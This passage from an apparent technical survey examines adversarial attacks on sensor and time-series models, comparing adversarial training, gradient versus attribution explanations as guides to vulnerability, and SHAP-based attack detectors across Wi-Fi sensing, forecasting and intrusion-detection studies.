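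Physical constraints had by far the largest effect. In one version of the attack, the researchers required the change to vary smoothly over time and be correlated across frequencies and antennas, as real indoor signals are. They also kept the altered data statistically close to the clean data. Under these constraints, the attack's average success rate fell to between 0.2% and 1%, and it was at most 5% even at 10 dB.

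Physically possible adversarial examples may be more common than this large drop suggests. The software applied the constraints after each step of an ordinary attack, so the search may have missed changes that satisfy them. A second test also gives a reason for caution. It used universal perturbations at 10 dB, which are single changes meant to mislead the network on many windows.

| Restriction on the universal perturbation | Average success |
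|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Averaged over many windows | 31.7% |
| Realistic correlations | 22.4% |
| Both | 0.8% |

When the changes only had to preserve realistic correlations, the attack still succeeded 22.4% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero only when the researchers also averaged the change over many windows, which is a design choice rather than a physical constraint.

The attacker in this evaluation changes the data just before they reach the network. Physics does not restrict such an attacker, who needs realistic signals only to avoid detection. According to the abstract, unconstrained tests substantially overestimate the danger from attackers who transmit their own radio signals. This is plausible because physics does restrict those attackers, but the evaluation tests the claim only indirectly, by altering recorded data.

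### Forecasts and anomaly alarms

Researchers judge an attack on a forecasting model by how much the error grows within a given budget, since a forecast has no label to change. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) attacked an LSTM that predicts a household's daily electricity use and another that predicts how many days remain before a hard disk fails. The table shows the root mean square error under their stronger attack, with budgets given as shares of the range to which they scaled the data.

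| Model | Clean data | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.076 | 0.129 (budget 5%) | 0.458 (budget 25%) |
| Hard-disk life | 0.072 | 0.134 (budget 1.2%) | 0.361 (budget 4.3%) |

The hard-disk result is more worrying, because the error rose fivefold when each value could move by less than 5% of the range. The electricity error rose sixfold, but only when each value could move by up to a quarter of the range. Krishan and colleagues describe the changes as almost invisible in their plots. That is hard to accept for the largest electricity changes, which an operator could probably catch with a simple check on how much consumption varies from day to day.

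An attacker can make an anomaly detector raise an alarm on normal readings or miss a real anomaly. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested both attacks, changing each reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations, on data from sources that included satellites, a Mars rover and computer servers. They report that the performance of leading detectors fell to as low as 0%. In one example, they attacked the method that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute uses to monitor a satellite, and it then classified the entire input as anomalous.

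An attacker can make a detector miss real anomalies or raise false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 windows are real anomalies and an attacker makes 5% of the normal ones trigger an alarm, operators get 495 false alarms for at most 100 real ones. False alarms may also be easier to cause than missed anomalies, because a detector is supposed to react to unusual readings and the attacker's change is itself unusual. Testers should repeat the experiment with random noise of the same size. If noise causes nearly as many alarms, the detector is too sensitive in general, and the engineer can try raising its threshold first.

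### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training is a defence that includes altered windows in the training data. The developer looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error of the output and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the worst change within the budget, which the software approximates with an attack on the current network. Training then adjusts the weights to get the altered window right. A variant called TRADES trains on the clean window and adds a penalty if the output changes under attack. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

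The Wi-Fi evaluation tested both methods at 20 dB. The table shows average F1 scores for adversarial training, and the "before" scores are averages across three networks.

| Networks and data | Clean data, before | Clean data, after | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, UT-HAR | 93.8 | 75.4 | 59.5 |
| Small, NTU-HAR | 95.8 | 95.0 | 76.3 |
| Small, NTU-HID | 94.8 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| Larger, UT-HAR | 96.3 | 97.8 | 89.0 |
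| Larger, NTU-HAR | 95.7 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
| Larger, NTU-HID | 99.8 | 98.4 | 91.2 |

Adversarial training barely reduced the larger networks' performance on clean data, and slightly improved it on two datasets. The small networks lost 18 points on clean UT-HAR data and remained more vulnerable to attack on every dataset. TRADES reduced that loss to 8 points. Attacks on the small networks then succeeded more often than after ordinary adversarial training (32.8% against 26.1%), but the F1 score under attack was also higher, at 62.2, probably because the networks classified more windows correctly before the attack. A network can therefore have a low attack success rate and still often be wrong without any attack.

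This is a problem for low-power devices, which need small networks. At four bytes per weight, the smallest network needs about 115 kB and the largest about 45 MB, which is too much for most microcontrollers. Adversarial training does not change the number of weights, so the finished network needs no more memory or time per prediction, but training takes more computation. In the Wi-Fi evaluation, the attack took 20 steps from each of 5 starting points, or about 100 gradient calculations before each update of the weights. The researchers ran this on desktop-class graphics processors. A developer can do the same and copy the finished network to the device, but a wearable that keeps learning from its user would have to repeat the work on its own chip or send the readings to a server.

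Krishan and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy on clean data after adversarial training against their stronger attack. The electricity model's error was 0.080 on clean data, close to the original 0.076, and 0.095 on attacked data. The hard-disk model's error on clean data fell from 0.072 to 0.013. An improvement that large suggests that the original model had not learned as much as it could, so it is weak evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy. It is unclear whether they calculated new attacks against the retrained models. If they reused attacks made for the original ones, the defence would look stronger than it is. A second defence, which disturbs the calculations inside the network during training, made the hard-disk forecasts worse than no defence under the weaker attack with the smallest budget.

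Adversarial training prepares a network only for the kind of change it saw in training, so a model trained against small changes to all channels may still fail if an attacker makes large changes to one device's readings. Kurniawan and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had examined how well adversarial training works against attacks through a few hacked sensors. They suggest looking for contradictions between devices, since an attacker who controls only the ankle sensor cannot see the wrist sensor's current readings. For the wearable, such a check could compare the accelerometer with the gyroscope, but both are in the same device, so an attacker who hacked it could make their readings agree.

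## What explanations reveal about adversarial vulnerability

Gradient-based explanations and adversarial attacks can both start by calculating how much a network's output changes when a sensor reading changes slightly. Some saliency maps therefore show where a network is vulnerable. Others, such as those from integrated gradients and SHAP, measure how much each reading contributed to the output, so they can identify the wrong sensor as vulnerable.

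### The gradient map as a map of vulnerability

Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss for a window $x$, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. An attacker wants to raise it. If $g_{t,c}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reading of channel $c$ at step $t$, a small change $\delta$ has roughly this effect:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}\,\delta_{t,c}.$$

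Suppose no reading may change by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest if the attacker raises every reading with a positive gradient by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every reading with a negative gradient by $\varepsilon$. Each reading then adds $\varepsilon|g_{t,c}|$ to the loss, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x)\big]\approx\varepsilon\sum_{t,c}|g_{t,c}|.$$

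This first-order estimate treats the slope of the loss as constant near $x$. A map of $|g_{t,c}|$ shows how much a small change to each reading can raise the loss. If an attacker controls only some sensors, we add up the values for those sensors.

The plain gradient map for the correct class, a familiar explanation, also ranks readings by vulnerability. The usual classification loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and its gradient is the gradient of $p$ divided by $-p$. The divisor is the same for every reading, so ranking readings by gradient magnitude gives the same order for the loss as for $p$.

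Small changes to the readings in a window can together raise the loss substantially. Suppose the wearable's network gives the correct activity a probability of 95%, and the loss gradient has an average absolute value of 0.01 across the window's 768 readings. With a budget of 0.1, changing each reading adds about 0.001 to the loss on average, and changing all of them adds about 0.77. By this estimate, the probability of the correct activity falls to 44%.

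Random noise is much less harmful. If all the gradients have the same size, random increases and decreases of $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is about 28 times smaller than the worst case ($\sqrt{768}\approx 28$). Tests with random noise are therefore weak evidence about attacks. *CoLaX* (2026), which presents an explanation method for time-series classifiers, reports an average rank correlation of 0.99 between explanations before and after adding noise. But this average includes only cases in which the classifier's label stayed the same, and a successful attack changes the label.

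Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, use the same relation to explain models that predict trading volumes. They define an input's sensitivity as the average rise in loss when an attacker changes only that input, by at most $\varepsilon$. This sensitivity equals $\varepsilon$ times the average size of the gradient, plus an error of at most about $M\varepsilon^2/2$, where $M$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the main term and quarters the error bound, so the estimate is most reliable for small changes.

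### Where the estimate fails

The estimate can miss vulnerability in confident networks. In the saturation example from the section on gradients, the output stays at 1 for every input above 1, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. Lowering the input by 0.5 has no effect, as the gradient predicts, but lowering it by 1.5 reduces the output to 0.5. An engineer who relies on the gradient would wrongly conclude that the network is safe against changes of any size.

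Interactions between sensors cause another error. Suppose a pump's alarm score is the larger of two vibration readings, 1.0 and 0.9. The gradient is 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.5, lowering only the first reduces the score to 0.9, because the second reading is then the larger. Lowering both reduces it to 0.5. The gradient map gives the second sensor no importance, even though the attacker must change its reading to get the score below 0.9. A window of 768 readings has almost 295,000 pairs that could interact, and the gradient at a single point shows none of these interactions.

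Attacks that recalculate the gradient after each small step can find some of what a single gradient misses. This may be why they did more damage than single-step attacks in tests by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues.

Finally, the estimate assumes that each reading can change independently. The readings from an accelerometer's axes cannot do this while the device is at rest, so the map may highlight changes that an attacker could make only by altering the data, not by manipulating the physical surroundings.

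### Contribution and sensitivity

Attribution answers a different question even when the network is perfectly linear and the gradient estimate is exact. Suppose a model computes an alarm score from three standardised sensor readings,

$$f(x)=0.5\,x_1+4\,x_2-x_3,$$

and raises an alarm if the score is positive. The readings are 6, 0.1 and 1. With a baseline of 0, the contribution of each sensor is its weight times its reading. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give this answer, so the choice of method makes no difference. With a budget of 0.5, the largest fall in the score that each sensor can cause is 0.5 times the size of its weight.

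| Sensor | Weight | Reading | Contribution | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | 2.75 |

An attacker who changes all three readings can lower the score from 2.4 to −0.35, which switches off the alarm. Sensor 2 accounts for 2.0 of the 2.75 drop, although it contributes little to the original score. The attacker doesn't need to change sensor 1, the largest contributor, because changing sensors 2 and 3 lowers the score to −0.1. An engineer who used the attribution scores to decide which sensor to protect would mistakenly choose sensor 1 over sensor 2.

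The attribution scores are more useful against a different attack, in which someone disconnects a sensor and the software fills the gap with zeros. The model's score then changes by exactly that sensor's contribution. Losing sensor 1 lowers the score to −0.6 and switches off the alarm, while losing sensor 2 only lowers it to 2.0. In general, attribution measures the effect of moving readings all the way to the baseline, and the gradient measures the effect of moving them slightly.

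Sensitivity also depends on how the tester sets the budget for each sensor. If engineers express sensor 2 in units ten times smaller, its reading becomes 1 and its weight 0.4. Its contribution is still 0.4, but a change of 0.5 in the new units lowers the score by only 0.2. Standardising the channels puts them on a common scale, but that scale may not reflect what an attacker can do to each sensor. With a separate budget $\varepsilon_c$ for each channel, the estimate becomes $\sum_{t,c}\varepsilon_c|g_{t,c}|$. Zhang, Li and colleagues adjust the budget in a similar way, because the inputs of a time series, unlike the pixels of an image, are not interchangeable.

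In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) found a difference between importance and sensitivity in a real network. They trained an LSTM to detect attacks in network traffic and allowed an adversary only to lengthen packets or the time between them. Even with these limits, about 80% of the malicious connections could pass as harmless after acceptably small changes.

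Whether these two features count as unimportant depends on how importance is measured. Hartl and colleagues measured it both by replacing a feature with values drawn at random from the data and by omitting a feature from the input of a network trained to cope with missing features.

| Feature | Fall in accuracy with random values | Fall in accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Packet length | 0.165 | 0.001 |
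| Time between packets | 0.024 | 0 |
| Destination port | 0.071 | 0.025 |

Leaving out packet length hardly affects accuracy, presumably because other features carry the same information. But the ordinary network still uses it, and replacing its values with random ones causes the second-largest fall in accuracy of all the features. Hartl and colleagues prefer leaving features out, because random values can create impossible combinations. The random-value result is still a useful security warning, though, since an attacker does not have to send realistic combinations of features.

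They also removed both features from the model, and the attack no longer worked. Accuracy per connection fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%, but accuracy per packet fell from 99.1% to 96.7%, so the detector needed more packets from a connection to recognise an attack. An engineer could similarly remove a sensor that is easy to hack if the model does nearly as well without it. If that sensor helps to detect falls, however, a delay in detection could matter more than the small loss in overall accuracy.

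### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Counterfactuals, like gradients, reveal sensitivity. In a 2020 survey, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write a targeted attack on an input $x_0$ as

$$\min_x\ d(x,x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y(x)=c',$$

where $d$ is a distance and $c'$ is the class that the attacker wants. A search for the closest counterfactual solves the same problem. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) also describes adversarial examples and CoMTE, a counterfactual method for several channels, with one general form of objective.

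For the linear alarm, the closest point at which the score reaches zero is

$$x=x_0-\frac{f(x_0)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w,$$

where $w$ holds the three weights. The readings change by about −0.07, −0.56 and 0.14, so most of the change falls on sensor 2. A person who reads this as an explanation learns that the alarm was close to switching off and that sensor 2 was decisive. The attribution scores point to sensor 1 instead. Neither explanation is wrong, but only the counterfactual shows the weakness.

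The two differ mainly in purpose and in what happens to the correct label.

| | Counterfactual explanation | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show a person what would change the output | Make the model answer wrongly |
| Usual limits on the change | Few readings, realistic values | A perturbation budget |
| Correct label after the change | Should match the new output | Stays the same |

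If a counterfactual removes a pump alarm by making the vibration much weaker, the altered signal could come from a healthy pump, and the model is right to change its answer. If a change smaller than the sensor's own noise is enough to remove the alarm, the pump is still faulty and the counterfactual is an adversarial example. Methods that only minimise the distance from the original signal are likely to produce adversarial examples.

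Engineers can use counterfactuals to find weaknesses in a network. If a counterfactual changes no reading by more than 0.05 and the correct label is still the original one, the network is not robust for that window at a budget of 0.05 or more. A distant counterfactual does not show that the network is robust. Native Guide, for example, only considers changes copied from a real recording, so a much smaller harmful change may exist.

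Liu, Du and colleagues treat many adversarial attacks as a form of interpretation. Near a given input, the gradient provides a linear approximation of the network. Its size for each input value shows how much that value matters locally, and its sign shows which way to move the value to change the output. They suggest that better explanations correspond to better attacks. For example, an attack can move the input against the averaged gradient that SmoothGrad calculates. They also compare integrated gradients with multi-step attacks, because both collect gradients along a path.

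The comparison works well for plain gradients and SmoothGrad but is misleading for integrated gradients, which multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. Its scores therefore measure each sensor's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to that sensor. In the linear example, it gives sensor 1 the largest score, while a many-step attack still does most of its damage through sensor 2.

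### Detecting attacks from unusual explanations

Attribution can still help to defend a model if an attack changes which inputs contribute to the output. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, built a detector on this idea in November 2025. It uses network traffic from 105 IoT devices, with 39 features per record, instead of raw sensor signals. The method works as follows:

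1. A feed-forward network learns to label traffic as harmless or malicious.
2. SHAP calculates the contribution of each feature for unaltered malicious traffic, giving a list of 39 numbers per record.
3. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild these lists.
4. For new traffic, the system calculates the SHAP values and raises an alarm if the autoencoder rebuilds them badly. The threshold is the error that only 1% of unaltered validation examples exceed.

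Training the detector requires no examples of attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 unaltered and 10,000 altered records for each of three attacks. They compared it with a second autoencoder, which they describe as adversarially trained.

| Attack | Missed by the SHAP detector | Missed by the comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| Single step along the gradient | 52 | 1,023 |
| Many small steps | 0 | 790 |
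| DeepFool (searches for the smallest sufficient change) | 96 | 3,351 |

The SHAP detector also raised fewer false alarms on the unaltered records (45, compared with 265 for the other detector), and its overall accuracy was between 99.3% and 99.8%. The method can work because an attack can change how important a feature is to the model. For example, the time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for unaltered traffic, but 2nd under the single-step attack and 4th under the multi-step attack.

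These results probably make the defence look stronger than it is. The attacks targeted the traffic classifier and did not try to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for changes that mislead the classifier while keeping the SHAP values normal. If one record in 10,000 is adversarial, the detector would raise about 45 false alarms for each true alarm.

The published SHAP values for the single-step attack and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features. This is implausible for two different attacks, especially as the detector missed a different number of examples from each. Sharma and colleagues also say in one place that they trained the comparison detector on adversarial examples and in another that they trained both detectors only on unaltered data. The comparison is therefore hard to interpret. Training the same autoencoder on the 39 features themselves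 would be more informative, because it would show whether the SHAP values improve detection.

The method may not work on the wearable. SHAP values for normal inputs form a stable pattern across traffic features, but in walking data the pattern shifts with the footfalls, and the autoencoder would have to learn every shift. Using one SHAP value per channel would avoid this problem, but six values may be too few to reveal an attack.

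*Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024) uses radio signals, which are closer to raw sensor data. It calculates SHAP values for individual samples of signals under attack and uses the samples with negative values to guide a defence. It also treats these negative values as evidence that SHAP works in this setting, but the evidence is weak because an unaltered signal can also contain samples that count against the correct class.

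Industrial operators also need to know which sensor an attacker has manipulated. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) examines whether attribution methods can identify that sensor after an anomaly detector raises an alarm. Fung and colleagues adapted eight methods to the task and modified a chemical plant simulator to generate more than 200 attacks. Identifying the sensor is difficult because one false reading can make correct readings from related sensors look wrong. The task also differs from predicting vulnerability because the attack has already happened.

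*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can manipulate explanations, so an operator should not treat a plausible explanation as proof that no attack has occurred.

### Do robust networks have clearer saliency maps?

Adversarial training can make the saliency maps of image models clearer. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) compares an ordinary and an adversarially trained network for detecting skin cancer. The adversarially trained network's maps were sharper and mostly highlighted the lesion. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports a related result for handwritten digits. The training protected the saliency maps themselves against small changes to the input and also improved them for unaltered images.

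The first-order estimate suggests a reason. Under a budget for each reading, adversarial training approximately minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x)+\varepsilon\sum_{t,c}|g_{t,c}|\Big].$$

The second term penalises the total size of the gradients. The same kind of penalty pushes most features of a sparse autoencoder to zero, so here it should leave large gradients only where the network needs them, and a map with fewer high scores looks clearer. Under a Euclidean budget, the penalty is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, which shrinks the gradients but is less likely to push individual ones to zero.

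Adversarial training produces a different network, so a clearer map of the new network does not explain the one that an engineer already uses. The new network may also rely on fewer kinds of evidence.

The evidence from time series is indirect. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that their ordinary models of trading volume were sensitive to different inputs after each training run, which suggests the models had learned accidental patterns. Their version of adversarial training reduced this problem. They also report that the adversarially trained model responded more to abnormal fluctuations, but they base this on a single example.

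*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports clearer saliency maps for synthetic time series and for handwritten digits treated as multichannel time series. Saliency guided training differs from adversarial training in that it hides inputs with small gradients and trains the network to give nearly the same output without them.

None of these studies tested the claim on sensor recordings. To test it directly, researchers could train the same activity-recognition network several times with adversarial training and several times without it, then compare the maps. Artificial signals with known informative frequencies would show whether the maps are more accurate as well as clearer. The Wi-Fi evaluation in the previous section already compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on sensing data, so its researchers could calculate the maps without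 designing a new defence.

Such a test should not simply reward maps that stay the same under attack, because a faithful map has to change if the attack makes the network rely on different readings. Sharma and colleagues' detector depends on this kind of change. In their comparison of saliency methods, Löffler and colleagues question whether a map should be robust when the model is not, and recommend evaluating both together.

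### An experiment that connects the two

An engineer who wants to protect a few sensors needs to know whether an explanation can identify the most vulnerable ones. The test is simple to describe:

1. Calculate one attribution score and one gradient score per sensor on a set of windows, and rank the sensors by each.
2. On other windows, run the same attack on one sensor at a time, then on the highest-ranked two, three and so on.
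3. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from attacking the lowest-ranked sensors and the same number of random ones.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines the usual removal tests of explanations. These tests replace input values with uninformative ones, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the most harmful change within a set limit.

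The linear example suggests that the gradient ranking should predict the damage better with small budgets, but that the attribution ranking may do as well or better with budgets large enough to replace a sensor's readings completely. Testers should therefore repeat the experiment with several budgets.

None of the studies covered here carried out the whole experiment on a classifier of sensor signals, but several did parts of it.

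| Study | Data | How it ranked the inputs | What the attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartl and colleagues | Network traffic | Importance and sensitivity | Two features an attacker can control |
| *SecureSense* | Wi-Fi sensing | No ranking | One antenna or frequency band |
| Kim and colleagues | Time series with several channels | Importance of each sensor | No attack |
| Liu, Liu and Jiang | Road sensors | Gradient | 10% of the sensors |
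| Zhang | Road sensors | Gradient, connections or position along a route | A few sensors |

*CAFO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that ranks sensors by their importance for classification. *SecureSense* (2022) attacks a single antenna or frequency band of a Wi-Fi system, and Kurniawan and colleagues attacked only the ankle device of their activity-recognition system, but neither study used an explanation to choose its target.

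The closest tests use road traffic forecasts. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) used gradients to choose 10% of the sensors in networks of 207 and 325 road sensors. Attacking these sensors raised the average forecast error for the whole road network from 1.98 to 6.13. The increase alone does not show that the gradients identified the right sensors to attack. In a separate demonstration, they changed the readings of a random 10% of the sensors by up to half. Forecast accuracy fell by 60% at those sensors during the morning rush hour and by up to 47% at neighbouring ones.

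Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, compared ways to choose the sensors. Ranking them by average gradient size was not consistently better than the other methods, although Zhang, in describing the method, calls it the strongest option for a few sensors. Choosing the sensors with the most connections was the worst option in three of four settings.

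This result is a reason for caution about gradient rankings, but it does not settle the question for classifiers. The attacks in Zhang's study targeted particular roads, and each road's forecast depends heavily on its own sensor. The attacks could also change readings by large amounts if the altered readings resembled real congestion, so a gradient ranking, which is based on small changes, may not apply. Neither traffic study tested SHAP, integrated gradients or any other attribution method.

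Engineers do not need to wait for this research if a device has few channels. The wearable has six, so a developer can directly test attacks on all 63 possible combinations of channels. A ranking would save much more work in a network of 300 sensors, where testing every group of three would take about 4.5 million attacks per window.
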